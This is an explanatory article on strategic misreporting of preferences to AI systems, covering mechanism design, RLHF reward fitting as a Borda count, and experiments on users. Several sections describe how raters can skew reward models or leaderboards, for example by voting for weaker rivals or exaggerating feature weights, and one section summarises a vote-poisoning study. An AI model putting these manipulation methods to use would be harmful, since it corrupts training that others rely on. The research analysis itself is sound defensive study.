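# Strategic misreporting of preferences to AI systems

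## When a report of preferences decides what a system does

Strategic misreporting of preferences means giving a false account of what one wants in order to change a decision that depends on it. Voters do it when they abandon a favorite who cannot win, and house buyers do it when they pretend not to care about a house they badly want. AI systems that learn what people want by asking them create the same opportunity. Developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Recommendation services adjust to ratings, and personal assistants act on instructions. In each case, someone who understands how the system uses reported preferences may get a better result by misreporting them.

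Most of the theory comes from two neighboring fields. Social choice theory studies rules that combine many people's preferences into one decision. Mechanism design studies how to build such rules when people know things about themselves that the designer does not, and will use that knowledge to their advantage. Researchers have applied both to AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, treats collecting human feedback as a mechanism design problem, because the raters whose comparisons train a model may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

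### The basic model

Each person has true preferences over the possible outcomes and sends the system a report, which may be a ranking, a rating, a comparison or a prompt. A rule turns everyone's reports into an outcome. A person's utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is by their true preferences. A misreport is a report that differs from the person's true preferences and that they chose for its effect on the outcome.

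Economists call the rule a mechanism. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). Setting the rule in advance matters because people can work out which lie would help only if they know roughly what the rule does with it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly describes raters as behaving strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers.

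Suppose three people share an office whose heating system asks each for a preferred temperature and sets the room to the average. Their ideals are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and each is happier the closer the room is to their ideal. If all three report honestly, the system sets the room to 21 degrees.

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write t for a person's true preferences, r for any other report they might send, R for the reports of everyone else, f for the rule and u for the person's utility. Then the rule is strategyproof if, for every person and every t, r and R,

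u(f(t, R)) ≥ u(f(r, R)).

A thermostat stuck at 21 degrees passes this test because no report affects it, so the property is worth little alone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which applies the definition to AI, also requires unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same preferences, the system must choose what is best by those preferences.

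Incentive compatibility asks for less. It requires only that honest reporting be an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by misreporting as long as the others are honest. With T for the others' true preferences and E for the average over what the person believes T might be, the condition is

E[u(f(t, T))] ≥ E[u(f(r, T))].

According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory*, each participant does best "to put their cards on the table". Strategyproofness is the strongest form of incentive compatibility because honesty is still each participant's best choice even when the others lie.

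Even the weaker condition can fail in very simple settings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a piano sale. The owner, Erika, and a buyer, Peter, each name a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher they trade halfway between the two. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. If Erika names a little more than her true value, she loses only the sales in which Peter's bid was barely above that value, which would have earned her almost nothing. In every other sale she gets a higher price. Peter has a similar reason to name less than his true value. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with simple linear bidding the piano is sold only when Peter values it at least 1/4 more than Erika does, so they miss some sales that would have benefited both.

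### Why a system would rely on what people say

A value learner, an AI system that infers what people want and acts on the inference, could try to ignore what people say and watch what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person values them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function is compatible with it, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior whatever the reward.

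Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not help identify what they want. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, and that they want exactly what they do. An explanation that reverses both the person's values and how they pursue them, so that they want the opposite and act against what they want, is about as simple as the correct one. These results assume that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. The further claim that the correct explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones rests on a qualitative argument about how intricate human biases are.

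One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples illustrates the difficulty with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with four tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the four tens. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing a large pot, and believe from his betting that he has them. Alice would make the same move with either of these opposite motives.

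To choose between such explanations, a system needs what the two authors call a normative assumption, a premise about values or rationality that no amount of observation can supply. What people say about themselves is an obvious candidate. The essay *Normative assumptions* starts from the premise that people's expressions of regret are accurate, then extends it to the idea that a system meant to learn human values might simply ask humans. It then objects that people lie, mislead and tell less than the whole truth, and that a database labeling some statements as lies just adds more human statements, which are open to the same doubt. Some proposals for value learning therefore count a statement as good evidence only where the person is probably being truthful about what is in their mind.

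Whether people report their preferences truthfully depends partly on their incentives, and so on the rule the system uses to act on those reports. If designers rely on stated preferences because behavior is ambiguous, they also lose an independent standard for detecting false statements. It is also much easier to misstate a preference than to live as if one held it.

### When lying pays

A single user gains nothing by lying to a system that faithfully serves them. If the system picks whatever outcome scores highest according to the user's report, an honest report already gets the user the outcome they most prefer. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes this setting as one where human and machine share a goal, so the human has an incentive to teach the machine well. A user may still have reason to misreport if the machine is faulty. For example,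 if a thermostat always heats two degrees short, a user who wants 20 degrees does well to ask for 22. This is technically a misreport, but it serves the shared goal by correcting for the machine's fault.

If one of the assumptions fails, people have a motive to misreport. The most familiar case is a system that also counts other people's reports. It maximizes some combination of everyone's utility, while each person cares about their own. Fickinger and colleagues observe that a strategic person will then act as if they like or dislike something more than they do, to shift the compromise in their favor. This harms others, which is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* classes misreporting as an externality, like pollution.

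A lone user also has a motive to misreport if the system's objective differs from theirs. A shopper who tells a store's assistant that they would pay 200 dollars for a coat can expect to see coats at about that price, so they may prefer to say 120. Economists call such statements, which are free to make and which the listener cannot check, cheap talk. The two motives can also occur together. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from the messages Twitter users sent it, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. In the analysis of Fickinger and colleagues, Tay's makers wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. The pranksters also wanted something different from what other users wanted, and they got it by sending a great many extreme messages.

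The last motive for misreporting is to restrain one's future self, which can arise without rivals or a wayward system. Someone who wants to save on heating, but knows they will beg for warmth by ten in the evening, may tell the thermostat in the morning that they cannot stand a room above 17 degrees. The statement is false, and its purpose is to keep them from turning up the heat that night. The usual reason for wanting such a restraint is present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever is immediate. The argument for the lone user fails here because it depends on the user having one set of preferences, and this person's preferences change between morning and evening.

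### The averaged thermostat

In the office with ideals of 18, 20 and 25, honest reports give 21 degrees, which is four too cold for the third occupant. If the other two stay honest, the third can solve for the report that produces 25:

(18 + 20 + r) / 3 = 25, so r = 37.

The third occupant reports 37 degrees only to bring the room to 25. But the second occupant can then restore 20 by reporting 5, after which the first can get 18 by reporting 12, and the third must report 58 to return the room to 25. The reports never settle, because each person can bring the room to their own ideal whatever the others report, and the three ideals differ.

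Now suppose the dial accepts only numbers from 15 to 30. The reports settle at 15, 15 and 30, and the room at 20. Each report is the best reply to the other two:

| Occupant's ideal | Sum of the other two reports | Report that would give the ideal | Best report the dial allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 45 | 9 | 15 |
| 20 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 25 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

The second occupant has to lie to get exactly the 20 degrees they want, because an honest report of 20 would put the room at about 21.7.

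This pattern is general. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analyzed votes in which people name a number within fixed limits and the outcome is the weighted average. To choose the best vote, a voter needs to know only the combined vote of the others. The voter names the number that brings the outcome to their ideal, if the limits allow it. Otherwise, they vote the minimum if the outcome would be too high and the maximum if it would be too low. Renault and Trannoy proved that the equilibrium outcome is unique and that everyone whose ideal differs from it votes the minimum or the maximum. The equilibrium is the median of a list that contains everyone's ideals and the outcomes that would result if only the person with the highest ideal voted the maximum and the rest voted the minimum, then only the top two, and so on up to all but one. For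 the office, the ideals are 18, 20 and 25 and the added outcomes are 20 and 25, so the equilibrium is 20.

The third occupant, who had the most to gain from exaggerating, ends up five degrees from their ideal, instead of four under general honesty. If they alone went back to reporting 25, they would be worse off still, because the room would fall to about 18.3. Whether the group as a whole loses depends on how discomfort is measured. The sum of the three occupants' distances from their ideals improves slightly, from 8 degrees under honest reporting to 7 in equilibrium, but if discomfort grows with the square of the distance, the total rises from 26 to 29. The reports are clearly worse evidence of what the occupants want. Two people who want 18 and 20 have both said 15, and a value learner that used those answers to heat the second occupant's home would leave it five degrees too cold. Much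 of this is specific to averaging. If the system had taken the median of the three reports, the third occupant's 37 would have had no more effect than an honest 25.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) calculated in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that in large groups the equilibrium differs from the true average by at most about 21 percent of the scale, or some three degrees on this dial. They also looked for real examples of the all-or-nothing votes the theory predicts. French firms pay a training tax that they may divide among schools and training programs, and most firms, especially small ones, give it all to one. This fits the theory, but a firm could instead do this because it cares about one school or dislikes paperwork. Marchese and Montefiori (2010) published the first experiment on the averaging rule. They found no strong misrepresentation, and the outcomes fell between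 the honest and the strategic predictions. So the equilibrium shows the direction of the incentive, but people may exaggerate less than it predicts.

### Misreports, mistakes and missing opinions

A report can be wrong without being strategic. Someone who has never lived with a thermostat may say 20 degrees when the warmth they want is 23. They have a preference but have failed to express it accurately. Raters have the same trouble with words like "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

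Other people have no settled preference to report, and survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes. In a 1964 study, Converse found that many respondents who were asked the same political question months apart answered almost at random. Preferences that people construct on the spot fall between non-attitudes and firm opinions, and they shift with the wording of the question. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. The effect on training data can be large. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

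Formal models also need to distinguish misreports from honest mistakes. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that even an honest rater's comparisons are partly random, so the better answer is only more likely to be chosen. They therefore define a misreport as answering throughout as if one had different values. Flipping single answers afterward does not count, because the rater might only be correcting mistakes.

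The surest sign of a misreport is that it changes with the rule for turning reports into a decision. If the third occupant had the office alone, they would report 25 instead of 37, whereas someone who confuses 20 degrees with 23 would still do so. Consistency tests, which check whether a person answers the same question the same way twice, are good at exposing non-attitudes but often miss lies. A rater who wants to push a model in one direction can do so consistently, so a developer who discards erratic raters may be left with a larger share of strategic ones.

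## How one rater can move a model trained on pooled feedback

What a strategic rater can achieve depends on how the developer turns comparisons into a model. RLHF has to produce one model from raters who disagree, and it does this in a way that closely resembles an old voting rule with well-known weaknesses.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts with a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many raters and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some newer methods learn from the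 same comparisons without a separate reward model.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the probability that a rater picks a is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by one point wins 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by three points wins 95 percent. Fitting estimates the scores from the raters' choices, so if raters pick a over b 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores put a about one point ahead.

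Each rater's data enters at the fitting stage, where the developer normally pools everyone's choices without regard to who made them. Raters never state a score or say how strongly they feel, but they can still distort the fit by picking the answer they like less in some pairs, or by picking their favorite kind of answer more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. The second method works because, under the formula, more consistent choices imply a larger gap in score.

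### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda count election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. In RLHF, the equivalent score is the average rate at which raters prefer an answer to each of the others.

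The reason lies in what the best fit requires. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the scores fit best when, for every answer a,

sum over rivals b of P(a over b) = sum over rivals b of the share of raters who picked a over b.

The left side rises with a's score, so an answer with more total wins gets a higher score, whichever rivals it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

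Suppose five raters rank answers A, B and C, and each ranking gives 2 points to the first answer, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Three raters prefer A, then B, then C. The other two prefer B, then A, then C. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B report the ranking B, C, A, then B wins by 7 to 6.

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
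| Two raters report B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The two raters lied only when they compared A with C. A still beats B by three votes to two, so a developer who checked the comparisons between the two leading answers would find nothing wrong. But the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points above A, which implies that raters will choose B over A 58 percent of the time, while in the data they do so 40 percent of the time. A language model trained to maximize the score then learns to give answer B.

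In this example, both raters must misreport to change the result, since one alone would only produce a tie at 7 points. The majority can also retaliate. If the three who prefer A report A, C, B, then A wins again with 6 points, and C, which all five like least, comes second with 5.

A successful misreport does not always reduce social welfare, because the Borda count does not measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. When everyone reports honestly, these students lose out, so they have a strong reason to misreport,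 and total welfare might rise if they succeeded.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how conflicting feedback combines in real reward models, using a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer for 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for one trained on the harmlessness half and 25 percent for one trained on both. These raters were following instructions rather than misreporting their preferences, and half of the data is far more than one person would supply. But the result confirms that a group judging by a different standard shifts the scores used to train everyone's model.

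### When lying about a third answer has a cost

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* is more favorable to pooled RLHF, under different assumptions. In its model, the trained system faces the same kinds of pairs that the raters saw and picks one option at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. On average, people fare as well as they would if the system picked a random rater for each question and followed that rater's choice. If raters always pick the option they prefer, no one can gain by misreporting.

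In the five-rater example, suppose the two raters who prefer B value it at 2, A at 1 and C at 0, and the system will face each of the three pairs once. Honest reports give each of them an expected total of 4.4. If both rank A below C, the total falls to 4.0, because the system now sometimes chooses C over A. In the earlier version, the lie did not reduce their total, because a model that always gives the top-scoring answer never gives C. A chatbot is closer to the earlier version, because it can give a vast range of answers and training pushes it toward the highest-scoring ones.

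The favorable result also depends on raters choosing consistently. If a rater's choices are partly random, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the rater always gains by exaggerating. Someone with a one-point preference for an answer would honestly pick it 73 percent of the time, but picking it 95 percent of the time moves the model further toward their preference. More exaggeration always moves it further, although the rater's share of the data limits the total gain. Whether this is dishonest depends on where the randomness comes from. If it comes from carelessness, a rater who "exaggerates" may simply be careful, but if it reflects how strongly people feel, the rater is taking influence from others.

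### Exaggerating a preference for one feature

Some newer RLHF methods fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons and then combine these functions explicitly. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that one rater can still manipulate the result. In their model, an answer has measurable features, and a rater's utility is the sum of those features weighted by how much the rater cares about each.

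Suppose answers are scored on two features, detail and humor. Answer a scores 1/2 on both, and answer b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on humor. The first rater cares only about detail, so their weights are (1, 0). The second cares only about humor, so their weights are (0, 1). The system picks the answer with the higher total utility. The first rater then reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike humor as much as they like detail.

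| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| First rater's utility as reported | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total as reported | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The system switches from a to b. The first rater's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that protects the worst-off rater by maximizing the lowest utility. In this case, the second rater cares equally about detail and humor, with weights of (1/2, 1/2). Honest reports lead to answer a, which gives both raters a utility of 1/2. If the first rater reports (1, −1) instead, answer a appears to give that rater zero utility, so the system picks b to protect the first rater. This lowers the utility of the second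 rater, whom the rule should have protected, to 3/8.

The loss can be far larger if the strategic rater exaggerates about a feature that no one cares about. In Proposition 3.4, Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single rater destroys almost all of the available welfare. In a version with eleven raters, ten give accuracy a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of cycling, also with a weight of 1. Answer a scores 0.99 on accuracy but doesn't mention cycling. Answer b scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on cycling, and 0.995 on bullet points, which none of the raters care about.

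With honest reports, the system picks answer a, for a total utility of 9.9. If it accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh rater can report a weight of 10 on bullet points and zero on everything else. Answer b then appears to be worth 9.95, and the system picks it. The true total falls to 0.1, all of which goes to the cycling enthusiast. The proposition covers any number of raters, and the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero.

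This worst case requires the eleventh rater to be able to report a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. A designer could block it by scaling all reports to the same overall strength, so that the bullet points would count for 0.995 against 9.9. But scaling would not help in the detail and humor example. Scaled down to the strength of an honest report, (1, −1) becomes about (0.71, −0.71), and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that full strategyproofness has a serious drawback of its own, and they offer a method based on medians as a compromise.

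### Demonstrations that overshoot

People can also teach a system by showing it what to do. A common approach, called feature matching, counts how often certain features occur in the demonstrations and trains the system to reproduce the average. A household robot might match the average number of minutes that its owners spend cleaning each room. Fickinger and colleagues worked out how a strategic demonstrator should respond. With N demonstrators, the ideal counts to show are

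N × (the counts the demonstrator wants from the system) − (the sum of everyone else's counts).

This is the calculation that led the third occupant of the office to report 37 degrees, applied to many features at once. Suppose three people each show the robot an hour of cleaning, and the first two spend 20 and 30 minutes in the kitchen. If the third wants the robot to spend 30 minutes there, they should spend 3 × 30 − 50 = 40 minutes there themselves. If they want 40 minutes, they would need to spend 70, which is more than the hour they have. The best they can do is spend the whole hour in the kitchen, which brings the average to about 37 minutes.

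Real demonstrations have many features, and the demonstrator can produce only some combinations of them, so the task is to find the feasible demonstration whose feature counts come closest to the ideal. Fickinger and colleagues proved that this best response can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some researchers had hoped that such calculations would be too hard for manipulators, since the number of possible demonstrations grows rapidly with their length.

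Their method chooses how often the demonstrator should be in each situation at each moment and which action they should take there, rather than searching through whole demonstrations. The frequencies at each moment must follow from those at the moment before under the rules of the environment. This makes the task a least-squares problem, which standard software solves quickly. In a test on a small simulated grid, the solver quickly found the best response, which differed from what the demonstrator would have done alone. The proof is less useful to someone who wants to manipulate a chatbot, because the situations are then all the texts a conversation might contain, which are impossible to list.

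### What the strategic rater has to know and want

Most of these manipulations require some knowledge of what other people will report. The demonstrator needs to know the sum of the others' counts, but not each person's count. A rater who lies about a third answer needs to know that it has no chance of winning. Suppose two of the other three raters in the Borda example rank the answers A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B. Honest reports make A the winner with 7 points. If the two who prefer B again report B, C, A, the winner is C with 6 points, the result they like least. Exaggeration is safer when there are only two options. In the detail and humor example, the first rater can push the weight on humor as far down as the system allows without knowing anything about the second rater.

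The rater must also care what the final model does. Users who vote on the answers of a chatbot they rely on plausibly care, as do activists who want it to favor their cause. Paid workers who may never use the model are less likely to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes these workers as ranking outputs according to some criteria, and someone paid to apply another person's criteria may be tempted to rush the work rather than try to influence the model.

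In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) assume that raters want influence for its own sake. In each round of their model, raters state the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of their reports. It then observes which answer customers preferred and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. A rater who wants to keep as much weight as possible should therefore be honest. For example, a rater who believes that an answer has a 70 percent chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

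The reweighting also helps the system find its most accurate rater. With a plain average, the gap between the system's total error and that of the best single rater can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Under Hao and Duan's rule, the gap grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks toward zero. They confirmed this in simulations with artificial raters.

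The scheme works because reports can be checked against a later observation, and because raters treat their own preferences as forecasts of what customers will like. If a rater knows their taste is unusual, the rule rewards them for predicting the majority's taste instead of reporting their own. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about the behavior of the final model rather than their weight in the average. Such a rater could answer accurately for many rounds to build up influence, then misreport in the last round, when losing weight no longer matters to them.

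### Strategic raters and data poisoners

A strategic rater has preferences that the system is meant to count, and misreports them to give them more weight. A data poisoner submits false data to make the system behave in a particular way, such as repeating an invented fact, which is not a preference the system was meant to count. The two call for different defenses. Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and try to limit the damage it can do. Mechanism designers assume that anyone may lie if they benefit from it, and try to set rules that remove the incentive.

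The closest test of the Borda weakness on real data involves ranking finished models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Fleisig and colleagues simulated a voter who tries to promote one model by voting for it whenever it appears and for the worse of the two models whenever it doesn't. Voting for the worse model is the same lie that the two raters told about A and C, and it lowers the scores of the favored model's strongest competitors.

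Many of the models in the data could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes, or 2 percent of the total. With up to 10,000 votes, 21 of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. A voter has to recognize the anonymous models to follow the rule, but Fleisig and colleagues could often identify them from the text of the answers alone. Their precision was above 80 percent for models with public weights, and they identified other models about 40 to 50 percent of the time. The votes were simulated and changed only a ranking. Since reward models use the same formula, strategic raters could shift a reward model's scores in the same way if they see the right pairs.

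Experiments that retrain a language model have mostly involved attackers who poison the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers, and trained two small open models on those votes mixed with ordinary feedback. Several hundred votes were enough to make the models favor invented facts in multiple-choice questions. Success depended much more on the number of hostile votes than on their share of the data, so adding honest feedback did little to dilute them. The effect was weaker when the models answered freely. They mostly reverted to what they had known before, although they did learn to write insecure code.

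Random errors do less harm than one would expect from their number. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on data in which a share of the raters' choices had been swapped at random. Halving the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers took swaps in 16 percent of the comparisons for a small reward model and 33 percent for a larger one. Random swaps affect all kinds of answers and weaken every preference in the data a little. A strategic rater can make every false choice favor the same outcome, so a dataset that tolerates many random errors may still be vulnerable to a few strategic raters.

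## Evidence that people change what they show a learning system

The manipulations described so far come from proofs, worked examples and simulations. They require a person to have some idea of how the system learns and to make an effort to exploit it, and it is not obvious that many people do. A platform's own records cannot show whether they do, because a skipped song looks the same in the log whether the listener disliked it or merely wanted fewer songs like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) therefore built their own music player and ran an experiment on it, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*.

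### The music player experiment

Their model contrasts two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses responses that maximize the expected total

E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)],

where Z is a recommendation, B is the user's response, U is the user's payoff and T is the number of recommendations.

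Suppose someone would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video. If they watch it, the next ten videos will all be about cats and worth 0.3 points each. If they skip it, the next ten will be varied and worth 0.5 each. Watching gives 1 + 3 = 4 points and skipping gives 5, so a strategic user skips a video they would have liked. If only two more videos were coming, watching would give 1.6 points and skipping 1, so the strategic user would watch. A naive user watches either way. Strategic behavior should therefore depend on what people believe about the algorithm and how much they stand to gain later. Cen and colleagues varied both.

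Researchers recruited 750 people online to use a music player and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone then used the player for five minutes as they would use Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, one group was told that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and a third was told nothing new. The player picked every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they had been told.

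| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Clicks on other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes matter, against told nothing | +2.9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Told that listening time matters, against told nothing | −3.0 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Promised recommendations, against not promised | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

Participants who were told that likes matter rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time matters. Cen and colleagues put the ratio at 1.9 in their abstract, though these averages give about 1.8. Participants who believed listening time mattered did not listen longer on average, which makes sense if they stayed longer on songs they wanted more of and left the others early. Their listening times varied more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction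 for multiple comparisons.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why an experimenter demand effect, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, cannot explain all of the results. Each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, so they were unlikely to guess that the study was testing the promise of recommendations. Participants also changed behavior that no one had mentioned to them. Those who were told about listening time used the like button less, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on controls such as pause. Finally, participants under 35 responded to the promise mainly by skipping songs quickly, and older participants mainly by rating more songs, although only the difference in skipping was statistically clear. A wish to please the researchers should not produce these age differences.

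These arguments work well against the idea that people merely followed the instructions, but less well against the possibility that the promise of recommendations made them pay more attention. Someone who expects to receive music has a good reason to rate more songs, and may rate them all honestly. The experiment shows that people adjust how much they tell a system, and through which channel, to fit their idea of how it learns, but it does not show how many of the likes were false.

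The descriptions of the algorithm had about the same effect on participants who expected no recommendations as on those who did. This is hard to explain as strategy alone, because participants who expected no recommendations had nothing to gain by responding to the descriptions. Cen and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from real music services, where likes do affect later recommendations. Those habits may have started as a strategy.

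### What people say they do on real platforms

Participants gave clearer examples of false reports in a survey after the experiment, when Cen and colleagues asked whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Another withholds likes from songs they enjoy so that their feed does not fill up with the same artist. A third likes videos they dislike, dislikes videos they like, and leaves things playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts, which withholds information without falsifying it.

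About 47 percent of participants described some kind of strategic behavior, 28 percent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted some people to agree.

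The Blink-182 fan was trying to help the system, and in the short run this kind of lie can benefit both the user and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyzes a repeated game in which a platform commits to an algorithm, the user chooses how to respond to it, and the platform updates its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule. As long as the algorithm stays fixed and the user and platform have similar interests, strategic responses can raise the platform's payoff because they give it information it would otherwise miss.

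Strategic behavior can mislead a platform that uses the data for another purpose. In the cat video example, the platform records a skip and concludes that the user dislikes cats. If it adopts an algorithm that no longer floods people with similar videos, the user would happily watch a cat video, but the platform would predict another skip. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can even do worse by considering a wider range of user types, which would normally improve its predictions. Switching to a less obvious signal, such as how long people pause over a post, helps only until users find out. Cen and colleagues argue that platforms would do better to adopt algorithms that give users no reason to strategize and guarantee them a minimum payoff, for example by offering a choice of algorithms.

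### Paying to teach a machine fairness

Likes cost nothing, so they reveal little about how much people care. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied responses that could cost participants money. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Across five experiments, participants who believed that their responses would train an AI proposer gave up money to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

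*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting 10 dollars, half from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants were told that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected more offers of 1 to 3 dollars than the control group did, but responded to offers of 4 to 6 dollars in much the same way.

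Participants may have rejected low offers for their own benefit, since a fairer AI would pay them more next time. In the second experiment, some participants therefore heard that only other people would face the AI. They rejected low offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group did. According to TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, the results were similar when participants heard that no one in the study would ever meet the AI.

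Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5 percent of what they had won in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a 3-dollar offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. Unlike the control group, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, so some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

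Whether these rejections count as misreports depends on what the AI is meant to learn. If it is meant to learn which offers people normally accept, the training groups misled it, because the control group accepted more offers. If it is meant to learn what people consider fair, the training groups' answers may be the better evidence.

When Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers more often. A developer therefore cannot count on restoring people's ordinary behavior by announcing that data collection has stopped. The persistence also raises doubts about how calculated the change was. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article about the research, Kool cautions that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences",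 and notes that the experiments may only have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants responded to offers and so trained an AI to respond to proposals. In a later session, the participants or other people would make proposals to the AI. A participant who expected to face it and wanted as much money as possible should have accepted every offer, since this would have earned money at once and trained the AI to accept stingy proposals later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues attribute to intuition rather than deliberation. The rejections are strong evidence against selfish calculation, but they don't rule out deliberation, because someone might think carefully and decide that a fair AI is worth a few cents.

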